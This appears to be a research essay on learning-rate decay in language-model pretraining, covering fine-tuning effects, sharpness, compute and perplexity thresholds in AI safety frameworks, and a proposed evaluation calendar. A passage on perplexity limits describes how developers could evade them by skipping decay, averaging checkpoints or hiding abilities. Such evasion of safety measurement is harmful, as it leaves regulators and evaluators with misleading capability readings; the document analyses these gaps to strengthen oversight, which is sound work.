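The team then fine-tuned each model for one pass through Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses, lowering the learning rate to zero along a cosine. They tried a wide range of peak rates and, for each model, kept the one that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares the responses with those of a reference model.

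### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table compares each undecayed model with its closest decayed counterpart. For models without mid-training, the counterpart is the WSD model whose learning rate decayed to zero. For models with mid-training, it is the model whose learning rate stayed constant in pretraining and decayed to zero in mid-training.

| Setting | Extra loss without decay (nats) | Before: no decay | Before: decay | After: no decay | After: decay |
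|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.071 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 53.1 |
| 8B | 0.114 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 53.6 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| 1B, mid-training | 0.062 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| 8B, mid-training | 0.102 | 62.4 | 64.5 | 44.7 | 42.2 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, mid-training | 0.055 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 32.3 |

The team used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so a fall from 66.3 to 55.0 does not mean the model got worse. After fine-tuning, the undecayed model leads in all six rows. Its lead over the best decayed model in each setting is smaller, between 0.3 and 1.4 points. The team gives no margins of error, but a lead in all six rows would be unlikely if decay made no difference.

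The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. In the first two rows, the undecayed models led on AlpacaEval and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On MMLU, the only test of academic knowledge in those rows, they trailed by about a point (35.9 against 36.7, and 42.7 against 43.7). The 8B models with mid-training differ more:

| Benchmark after fine-tuning | No decay | Decay in mid-training only | Decay in pretraining only |
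|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 34.5 | 47.3 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.4 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 40.2 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| BBH | 31.2 | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| MMLU | 42.9 | 44.3 | 49.5 |

For the model in the last column, the learning rate decayed to 10% of its peak and stayed there through mid-training. Without GSM8K, all three averages fall between 43.0 and 43.6, and the undecayed model no longer leads. The models in the first two columns scored 52.8 and 53.9 on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left the first model's score nearly unchanged and apparently lowered the second's by 19 points, although the prompt also changed, from eight solved examples to one.

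### Sharpness and how the team measured it

The team's explanation is that decay leaves the model in a sharper part of the loss landscape, where the same change to the weights raises the loss by more. They define sharpness as the sum of the loss's curvatures along every weight:

$$\text{Sharpness}(\theta)=\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

The Hessian $H$ contains all second derivatives of the loss. For a model with a billion weights, it has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to compute. The team drew 50 random vectors $z$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and averaged $z^\top H z$ over them. Because the product of two random signs is positive as often as negative, the off-diagonal entries cancel out on average and the sum of the diagonal entries remains.

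Sharpness, measured every 4,000 steps on held-out pretraining text and on fine-tuning text, rose steadily under the cosine and linear schedules and rose under WSD once the decay began. The decayed models ended two to three times as sharp as the undecayed ones. Among the 1B models, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. With only seven schedules to compare, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

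The two-direction valley helps explain why a high learning rate keeps a model out of sharp regions. Each step multiplies the distance from the river by $1-rh$, where $r$ is the learning rate and $h$ the curvature. If $h$ is greater than $2/r$, each step lands the model farther from the river than the last, until it leaves the region. Cutting the rate to a tenth raises that limit tenfold, so the model can settle in regions that were too sharp before. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule, since they train with noisy gradients and optimizers that rescale each step.

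### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Sharpness matters because fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that suit the new data, which can damage what the model learned in pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an approximation for the damage. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on pretraining text rises by about

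$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature along the direction of the change. Suppose fine-tuning moves a raw and a decayed model equally far and raises the raw model's loss by 0.05 nats. If the decayed model is 2.5 times as sharp in that direction, its loss rises by 0.125 nats. The extra 0.075 is more than the 0.071 nats that decay gained for the 1B model.

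The Carnegie Mellon team varied the decay length for a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. A decay over 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss. The shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning the code and forgetting the earlier text. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even where they made the base model worse.

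They also reduced sharpness without changing the learning rate, which tests the explanation more directly. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization, first shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, then updates the model with the gradient measured there. This favours regions where small changes to the weights do little harm. They applied it to OLMo-2-1B during 50 billion tokens of mid-training, with the same decay as the standard recipe. The resulting base model scored 42.9, slightly below the standard model's 43.2. When they fine-tuned both models to the same loss on the new data, the sharpness-aware model lost 31% less of its benchmark performance on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on Tülu 3. It showed no improvement on a music dataset. A decayed model can therefore be fairly robust, so a developer can have both a low base loss and good fine-tuning.

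Rofin and colleagues looked for the same effect in models released by other developers. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell. Forgetting in SmolLM3 jumped at the same point. They call this evidence correlational, and they did not test how well the fine-tuned models performed on the new task. They also found that lower learning rates in fine-tuning cause less forgetting, so a decayed model's disadvantage depends partly on the learning rate used to fine-tune it.

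Other training settings can also reverse the ranking. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each training step. For a 1B model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the standard strength of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

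### A contrary result and a qualification

*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its instruction-following models did much better when they started from annealed base models. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the learning rate, because most of the models had already been through a cosine decay before the annealing phase began. That phase also prepared the models for fine-tuning, since it used about 500 million tokens of selected text, instruction examples, and synthetic questions and answers.

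Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, attribute part of the damage to the abrupt switch from pretraining to fine-tuning. They started with a mixture of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses and gradually shifted to the fine-tuning loss alone, which made heavily trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B less brittle. Their checkpoints differed in training length, not decay, but the result suggests that a gentler start to fine-tuning might also shrink the undecayed models' lead.

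### Fine-tuning as a test of a raw checkpoint

These results suggest that an evaluator in the middle of a run might fine-tune a raw checkpoint instead of only prompting it. Nobody in these studies tested how well that predicts the finished model's scores, but the Tohoku team's settings suggest why it might work. In the first set of runs, both undecayed models did best with a fine-tuning rate that started at 0.0003, their pretraining peak, and fell to zero. On the valley picture, fine-tuning was their decay phase. Most of the decayed models did best at 0.0001 or lower. The best rate for an undecayed model did not always match its peak, though. The one trained on 2 trillion tokens without mid-training did best at 0.0001, a third of its peak.

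A raw checkpoint that looks weak when prompted may therefore show most of its ability after fine-tuning, or even outperform a decayed checkpoint. The 8B model without mid-training fits this, as it was 0.114 nats behind before fine-tuning and only a point behind on MMLU afterwards. However, it had not looked very weak when prompted, since its average of 66.3 on simple benchmarks was higher than that of all four cosine and linear models.

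Among the 8B models with mid-training, the undecayed model scored 42.9 on MMLU after fine-tuning, 6.6 points below the model that had decayed in pretraining. The team fine-tuned the undecayed model at a learning rate of only 0.000001 because that gave the best AlpacaEval score, but this rate may have been too small for the weights to settle. An evaluator interested in biology or computer security should therefore try several learning rates and choose the one that scores best on held-out tasks from that field. Neither fine-tuning nor merging can supply knowledge from pretraining data that the model has not yet seen.

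Kotha and Liang's small-model experiments give some support for starting from raw checkpoints. The usual approach in these experiments was to finish a cosine run, reset the optimizer and fine-tune on a second cosine schedule. Placing the same scarce data at the end of a single WSD run gave a lower loss. The usual approach would have needed 6.37 times as much mathematical text, or 9.92 times as much code, to match it. Kotha and Liang infer that fine-tuning would benefit from starting before the decay, and they ask developers to release raw checkpoints with the optimizer's state.

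### Reinforcement learning

The comparisons of raw and decayed models above all used supervised fine-tuning, mostly in short runs, on models with at most 8 billion weights. Developers of the strongest models also use long reinforcement learning, which may change the weights differently. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens with a cosine schedule and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. If that holds for larger models, the extra forgetting in decayed models may matter less after reinforcement learning.

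The same experiments show that prompting can greatly understate a raw checkpoint's ability. At 4 billion tokens, with the learning rate still about 98% of its peak, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems when prompted with eight examples. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it solved about 18% without any examples. Some repeat runs on the earliest checkpoints produced no improvement, so one failed run is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Checkpoints that more often solved a problem at least once in several attempts also tended to do better after reinforcement learning, so evaluators can use this measure as a first check that takes less compute.

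Bansal and colleagues did not compare these checkpoints with decayed ones from runs of the same length. The closest evidence on longer reinforcement learning comes from *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), in which researchers mid-trained one pretrained model in six ways, varying the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and then ran 6,000 or 12,000 updates of reinforcement learning. A strong score straight after mid-training was not enough to identify the best starting point, so they waited until after reinforcement learning to choose one.

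## Compute and perplexity thresholds in safety policies

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and explain how and when the company will test for them. Some of the earliest frameworks scheduled tests by growth in training compute. Such a schedule can miss capability gains during the decay phase, because compute hardly grows in that phase.

### What the timing rules require

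The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for the next level of dangerous capability "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method needs half as many operations as an older one to get the same result, a model trained with it counts as having twice the compute. The policy also required the tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It added a safety buffer of six times effective compute so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous.

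Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the factor of four but applied it to the results of initial automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. Anthropic would fully assess a model if it beat the last fully assessed one by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would give, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies on risk reports due every three to six months.

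The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set a stricter multiple, calling for tests "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Version 2, from April 2025, has no such multiple and covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, including important agents that only OpenAI staff use.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced both numbers with regular testing and alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before the next round of tests.

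The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to set their own trigger points for lighter tests during development, based for example on time, training compute or the stage of development. They also carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. A developer could make the end of the decay phase a trigger point, but the Code doesn't require it.

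Fixed compute multiples have therefore become less common. They still matter because the EU code allows them and any developer that wants an early warning must decide how much training to allow between tests.

### How much compute the decay phase adds

For a fixed model and passage length, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. If the decay takes up a share $d$ of the run, compute grows during the decay by a factor of

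$$\frac{C_{\text{end}}}{C_{\text{start}}} = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

With $d = 0.2$, the factor is 1.25. The runs described earlier differ widely:

| Run | Share of training in the final decay | Growth in compute during the decay |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 4% | 1.04 times |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 25% | 1.33 times |
| Puro-2B | 69% | 3.2 times |

A rule that requires a test each time training compute doubles is certain to require one during the learning-rate decay only if the decay takes up at least half the run. The decay must take up at least 75% of the run if the rule requires a test at every fourfold increase, and at least 83% if it requires one at every sixfold increase.

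With a shorter decay, whether a rule requires a test during the decay depends on when the last test took place. If that test was equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle on a logarithmic scale of compute, the probability that a rule with multiple $m$ requires a test during a 20% decay is $\ln 1.25/\ln m$. This is 32% for a doubling, 16% for a fourfold rule and 12% for a sixfold rule.

The worst time to test is just before the decay, on the raw checkpoint. The test restarts the compute count, and if the decay takes up the last 20% of training, the finished model has used only 1.25 times the compute of the checkpoint that passed. A rule requiring tests every three months can also miss the decay. In a 90-day run, a 20% decay lasts 18 days, so a scheduled test has only about a one in five chance of falling within it.

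### Effective compute has more than one answer

Raw compute takes no account of how good a model is, and effective compute was meant to fix that. One way to measure it, which Anthropic's 2023 policy gave as an example, is by loss on a test set. Developers fit a baseline curve $L_b(C)$, which gives the loss that the older methods reach with compute $C$. The effective compute of a new model with loss $L$ is then the value that solves

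$$L_b(C_{\text{eff}}) = L$$

The baseline can be either a raw or a decayed checkpoint, and the choice matters because the two have different losses at nearly the same compute. In the earlier worked example, which uses the formula of Tissue and colleagues, the loss of a 60,000-step run fell from 2.752 nats at step 48,000, just before the decay, to 2.669 at the end.

Compared with finished runs, the raw checkpoint looks weak. By the same formula, a finished run matches the checkpoint's 2.752 after only about 24,600 steps, so effective compute rises 2.4 times during the decay. The decayed model looks very strong if the baseline comes from constant-rate runs, because a constant-rate run needs about 365,000 steps to match it. That is 7.6 times the 48,000 steps at the start of the decay. The earlier sixfold figure counts from the end of the run. A developer could also use separate baselines for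 raw checkpoints and finished models, but would then find only the 1.25-fold growth in raw compute.

| Baseline | Growth in effective compute, 20,000-step run | Growth in effective compute, 60,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate baselines for raw and finished models | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| Finished runs only | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Constant-rate runs only | 2.1 times | 7.6 times |

For the longer run, a fourfold rule would require a test during the decay under the last baseline, but not necessarily under the other two. Under the last baseline, the gain from the decay would also exceed the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

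These multiples come from one small model of fixed size. In a company's real baseline, model size would grow with the compute budget, so loss would fall faster with compute and the multiples would be smaller. The order of the three rows would stay the same as long as decay lowers the loss.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy measures effective compute by test results, so the same ambiguity applies to benchmark scores, which respond to decay less evenly than loss does. It also affects a common shortcut, described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe, and if the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can treat its risk as acceptable. This comparison makes the new model look safer than it is when the new model is a raw checkpoint and the older one is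 finished. The Forum does caution that benchmark tests on an early-stage model may not be informative before fine-tuning.

### From compute to perplexity

Some laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and laws in California and New York use a threshold of $10^{26}$. These thresholds are becoming less reliable indicators of capability. According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

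OpenAI's chief scientist had by then proposed a different measure. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart shows the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

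Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki named neither the limit nor the milestone.

He also published measurements for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They report that the measurements use a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase, and they found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

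Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he saw three drawbacks. (Other companies have no access to OpenAI's codebase, so the two curves cannot be read against each other.)

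One drawback of loss thresholds is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. According to 机器之心, citing Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier.

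The remaining objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Once a policy sets a limit based on loss, a developer benefits from a higher loss, and customers would not notice because they do not pay for low pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says one way to make loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning is to change the learning-rate decay at the end of training.

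### Which checkpoint does the limit apply to?

OpenAI's chart gives loss for "base models", and Kaplan writes of "raw pretrained LLMs". Both terms mean that the model is measured before post-training, but neither specifies whether the learning rate must have finished decaying or how low it must be. Kaplan's "raw" means that the model has not been through reinforcement learning, which can be true before or after the learning rate decays. His objection about the end of training suggests that he means models that have finished pretraining, but a company can finish pretraining without ever lowering the learning rate.

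OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on the company's test set, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Suppose a finished model also has a loss of 0.732, and that learning-rate decay lowered its loss by 2.45%, the figure von Rütte and colleagues found for diffusion models. Without the decay, its loss would have been about 0.750. The difference of 0.018 is nearly two thirds of the gap between the two OpenAI models, or about six weeks of progress at the 2026 rate that Cotra and colleagues measured. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be quite different, because nobody has published the size of the effect for models like these.

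With a limit of 0.74, the developer in this example would stay within the limit throughout the stable phase and cross it during the decay. If the limit applied only to the latest saved checkpoint, the developer would learn of the breach after it had happened. If it applied to the finished model, the developer would have to forecast the final loss before starting the decay. The annealing laws might be accurate enough for that, since their errors on new schedules were mostly between 0.2% and 0.8% of the loss, or 0.0015 to 0.006 here.

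A company could also stay in the stable phase and keep its official loss above the limit indefinitely. Anyone with several of its checkpoints could then average them to get a model whose loss is below the limit. A limit on training runs might not cover the averaged model.

Skipping learning-rate decay to satisfy a limit is a practical concern because the final product might be little worse for it. The Tohoku team's undecayed models scored better on average after fine-tuning than decayed ones, though that evidence comes only from small models.

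The data used in the decay phase also affects the loss. Developers often add code late in pretraining, which would probably lower the loss more on a codebase test set than on general text. Two companies with equally capable models could get different loss readings because one introduced its code earlier.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a cruder way to evade a perplexity limit than skipping the learning-rate decay. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet could still be extremely capable. They suggest that technical auditors inspect the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company has hidden. If the company skipped the decay, that extra training could be a decay branch, a short run that continues from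 the existing checkpoint while lowering the learning rate.

An auditor would need to fix the length, final learning rate and data of the short decay branch, then use either the branch's loss or a merged model's loss, whichever is lower. This would remove most of the advantage of stopping early, but it would not make all schedules equal, because a decay that takes up most of a run also teaches the model new things, which a short branch cannot reproduce.

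Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a test set shared by all companies. They support the proposal despite its flaws because they expect that a standard could improve over time, but they warn that it is sometimes unclear what counts as gaming, for instance when a company changes its training objective. Learning-rate decay raises the same problem. A developer may have good reasons to keep the learning rate high, such as planning to continue the run or expecting better results from fine-tuning, so an auditor could not infer bad faith from the schedule alone.

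Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that how a model divides text into tokens affects its perplexity, and that OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He suggests starting with comparisons between models in the same family. Even those require a consistent choice of checkpoint, because measuring one generation before learning-rate decay and the next after it would overstate the progress between them.

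### The final tests still catch the finished model

A safety policy can still require testing before release even if one of its rules skips the decay phase. OpenAI's framework covers new deployments, and the EU code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company. If evaluators test the finished model, the results reflect everything that decay, new data and post-training have added.

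Companies are also adding checks between the end of training and internal use. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to staff, who can test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait some days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. This wait would begin after the learning-rate decay, so evaluators would have time to test the finished model.

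A company that misses a test during the decay loses warning time. If a raw checkpoint passes comfortably and the finished model fails three weeks later, the company can still withhold the model, but the weights already exist, and it has had no time to strengthen its security before creating them. Tests before release protect the public from a deployment decision based on an outdated score, but the company can know what security it will need when the decay ends only by making an estimate before the decay starts.

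## When to test: an evaluation calendar for a 25-trillion-token run

A developer who wants an estimate before the decay starts has to decide which checkpoints to test, when and how. The plan below covers a run with the same schedule as *Nemotron 3 Super*. The learning rate stays constant up to 20 trillion tokens, then falls along the one-minus-square-root curve until 25 trillion, and the data mixture changes when the decay begins. The plan is based on the evidence on decay and is not a published standard. To turn tokens into dates, suppose the run takes 100 days at a steady 0.25 trillion tokens a day.

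### Spacing tests by learning rate

Five evenly spaced tests would fall at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 trillion tokens. The learning rate is still at its peak for the first four, so the whole decay happens in the 20 days between the last two. If the model improves sharply in that time, the developer won't find out until the run is over.

It makes more sense to space the tests by learning rate. Dremov and colleagues found that the loss closely followed the learning rate under many decay shapes, so tests at equal drops in the rate should split the late fall in loss into roughly equal parts. With the square-root shape, the rate has dropped by a share $d$ of its peak after

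$$t = 20 + 5d^2$$

trillion tokens. The last column of the table adds up the learning rate over the decay so far, as a rough measure of how much the model has learned from the new data.

| Tokens (trillion) | Day | Learning rate | Share of the decay's tokens | Share of the decay's summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20.31 | 81 | 75% | 6% | 16% |
| 21.25 | 85 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
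| 22.81 | 91 | 25% | 56% | 84% |
| 25.00 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the five tests come within five days, because the square-root curve is steepest at the start. A straight-line decay would put the middle three at 21.25, 22.5 and 23.75 trillion tokens. (NVIDIA stopped at 1% of the peak instead of zero, which moves these dates by less than 0.1 trillion tokens.)

### Why scores may lag behind the rate

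The loss takes time to respond to a lower learning rate, and in the experiments by Tissue and colleagues the lag was longest after the steepest cuts. The test at 20.31 trillion tokens is therefore the most likely to come too early. In their formula, most of the effect of a cut arrives within about 1,000 steps, which is one checkpoint interval in the NVIDIA run. Waiting for one or two more checkpoints should therefore be enough if the formula holds for such a large model.

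Benchmark scores can lag further. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer, if the loss falls in four equal steps, the success rate rises from 10% to 12.8%, 16.5%, 21.2% and then 27.2%, so the last step adds about twice as many points as the first. The model has also had little time to learn from the new data by the second test. A flat score at 20.31 trillion tokens is therefore weak evidence that the decay will add little.

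Noise is another problem with closely spaced tests. *ZGCM-1* attributes the differences between neighbouring checkpoints on three benchmarks to sampling noise as much as to real change, and also reports averages over five checkpoints. Averaging works well in the stable phase. Just after 20 trillion tokens, however, five checkpoints spaced 25 billion tokens apart would cover a 14% drop in the learning rate, and averaging them would blur the rise the evaluator is looking for. At that point, it is better to use more questions per test.

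### Four ways to test in the stable phase

Before the decay, an evaluator can test a raw checkpoint, a merge of recent checkpoints, a fine-tuned checkpoint or the final checkpoint of a decay branch. The costs in the table do not include running the tests.

| Model tested | Extra training, as a share of the run | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw checkpoint | None | The effects of decay, planned data and post-training |
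| Merge over 500 billion tokens | None, but the checkpoints take up storage | Planned data, whatever a long decay teaches, and post-training |
| Checkpoint fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens | 0.4% for each learning rate tried | Knowledge from pretraining data still to come |
| Decay branch of 0.5 trillion tokens | 2% | Later pretraining, the rest of a long decay, and post-training |

Raw checkpoints are good for following the trend because they need no preparation and nothing about them changes from test to test. According to Dremov and colleagues, they predict recently seen training text unusually well, so the loss has to be measured on text outside the training data. Merging takes only slightly more work and recovered 2 to 4 points on NVIDIA's average, so a merge is the better routine test of how strong the model is.

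Fine-tuning, at several learning rates, is worth adding for abilities that a base model shows poorly when prompted, such as using software tools.

A decay branch comes closest to the finished model, especially if it uses the planned data, but a short branch cannot fully replace a long decay. Adding more short branches does not solve this. Dremov and colleagues ran four decays from one checkpoint on separate data and averaged the results, which still did worse than a single longer run with the same total training.

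### Calibrating the cheaper tests

One early branch can show how far the tests that need less compute fall short. Suppose the developer splits off a branch at 10 trillion tokens and trains it on the planned data to 10.5 trillion while lowering its learning rate to zero. The evaluator then gives the same test to the branch, the main run's raw checkpoint at 10.5 trillion tokens, and a merge of the checkpoints just before that one.

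It helps to measure the differences in log-odds, which keep a correction from pushing a score above 100%:

$$\ell(S)=\ln\frac{S}{1-S}, \qquad G=\ell(S_{\text{branch}})-\ell(S_{\text{raw}})$$

Here $G$ is the gain from the branch. Take these invented scores on a test of computer-security skills:

| Tokens (trillion) | Raw | Merged | Decay branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| 15 | 37% | not tested | not run |
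| 20 | 41% | 44% | not run |

In log-odds, the branch scores 0.36 above the raw checkpoint and 0.22 above the merge. Adding these corrections to the raw and merged scores at 20 trillion tokens gives two estimates of what another short branch would score there, about 50% and 49% respectively. If the estimates differed by much more than the noise, at least one correction would be out of date, and the evaluator would need a new branch.

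The finished model also has another 5 trillion tokens of training, so the forecast for the end of the run is

$$\ell(\hat S_{25})=\ell(S_{\text{raw},\,20})+P+kG$$

where $P$ is the ordinary progress expected over those tokens and $k$ is a safety factor. If $P$ equals the raw model's progress from 15 to 20 trillion tokens, the forecast is 54% with $k=1$ and 63% with $k=2$. A developer whose safety policy sets a threshold at 60% would see a comfortable 41% on the raw checkpoint, but should prepare for a finished model above the threshold.

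The factor of two is a judgement. With 500 questions and independent errors, sampling noise alone could make the true gain about 1.7 times the measured one. The factor also has to allow for the gain growing over the run, as Ajroldi and colleagues found in smaller models, and for the full decay containing ten times as much of the new data as the branch. If that data concentrates on the field being tested, a factor of two may be too low.

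The method fails when every score is zero, which is common on hard tests of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers trying tasks of graded difficulty, partial credit, and separate tests of component skills. Any of these could give the raw checkpoint a score above zero.

### When to run a full evaluation

The tests so far are mostly automated and take hours or days. A full evaluation adds experts, who try to bring out dangerous abilities and judge what the model could help someone do. The Forum estimates that this kind of assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, or longer if early findings need follow-up.

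The learning-rate decay is planned to start on day 80. A two-week evaluation that began that day would end on day 94, when the learning rate had fallen to 16% of its peak. To have results before the decay starts, the developer can start a second branch at 16 trillion tokens. If it runs alongside the main run at the same speed, it finishes on day 66, which leaves two weeks for the evaluation. Comparing the two branches also shows whether the gain has grown. Together they add 4% to the run's training, compared with the 16% that NVIDIA estimated for a conventional set.

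If the results are worrying, the developer can stop the run or extend the stable phase while improving security, though the existing raw checkpoints need protection too.

**A change in the data mixture** deserves its own evaluation, even if it comes months before the decay, because new data can raise a score at any learning rate, as the legal texts did in NVIDIA's later trials. In the present run, the mixture change and the decay coincide, so a branch on the planned data covers both. A fall in loss needs only quick benchmark tests. As a trial, NVIDIA switched its model to a more precise number format at 19 trillion tokens and trained it until 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no benchmark score showed a lasting gain.

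**Evaluators should test the finished model before anyone uses it, including staff.** Pretraining can continue after the decay ends. NVIDIA trained its model on another 51 billion tokens at the final learning rate so that it could handle very long documents. Evaluators should test the model after such steps, and again after post-training. Testing before use will not catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

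The whole calendar then looks like this:

| Day | Tokens (trillion) | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 | Up to 20 | Regular automated tests of raw and merged checkpoints |
| 40 to 42 | 10 to 10.5 | Run the first decay branch and calibrate the cheaper tests |
| 64 to 80 | 16 to 20 | Run the second branch, then fully evaluate it |
| 80 | 20 | Update the forecast and decide whether to start the decay |
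| 81, 85 and 91 | 20.31, 21.25 and 22.81 | Run automated tests and compare them with the forecast |
| 100 onwards | 25 | Fully evaluate the finished base model, and again after post-training |

If a score during the decay already exceeds the forecast for the end of the run, the developer should pause training and run a full evaluation. This is most useful around day 85, when half of the learning-rate drop remains.

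### A cosine run

A cosine schedule has no distinct start of decay to plan tests around. Over a 25-trillion-token run, the learning rate completes a quarter of its total drop by 8.3 trillion tokens, half by 12.5 trillion and three quarters by 16.7 trillion. Evenly spaced tests therefore work reasonably well. If they are 5 trillion tokens apart, no interval contains more than 31% of the drop, and the last contains only about 10%.

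Calibration is harder, though, because each checkpoint has already been through a different amount of decay. A correction measured at 10 trillion tokens would be too large at 20 trillion, so the evaluator would need several branches or a formula that includes the learning rate. The evaluator would still need to run full evaluations when the data changes and on the finished model.

### If post-training matters more

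The main objection to this calendar is that leading models now gain much of their ability in post-training, so a few points from learning-rate decay may hardly matter by comparison. Recent evidence supports much of this objection. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 47.9%, even with a lenient reading of the base model's answers.

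They also fine-tuned models that had little or no pretraining. With 14 billion weights, the average score was 29.0% with no pretraining, 42.2% after 10 billion tokens, and 44.8% for the released base model, which was trained on 18 trillion. On this test, all the pretraining after the first 10 billion tokens added only 2.6 points to the score after fine-tuning, so the learning-rate decay probably added little.

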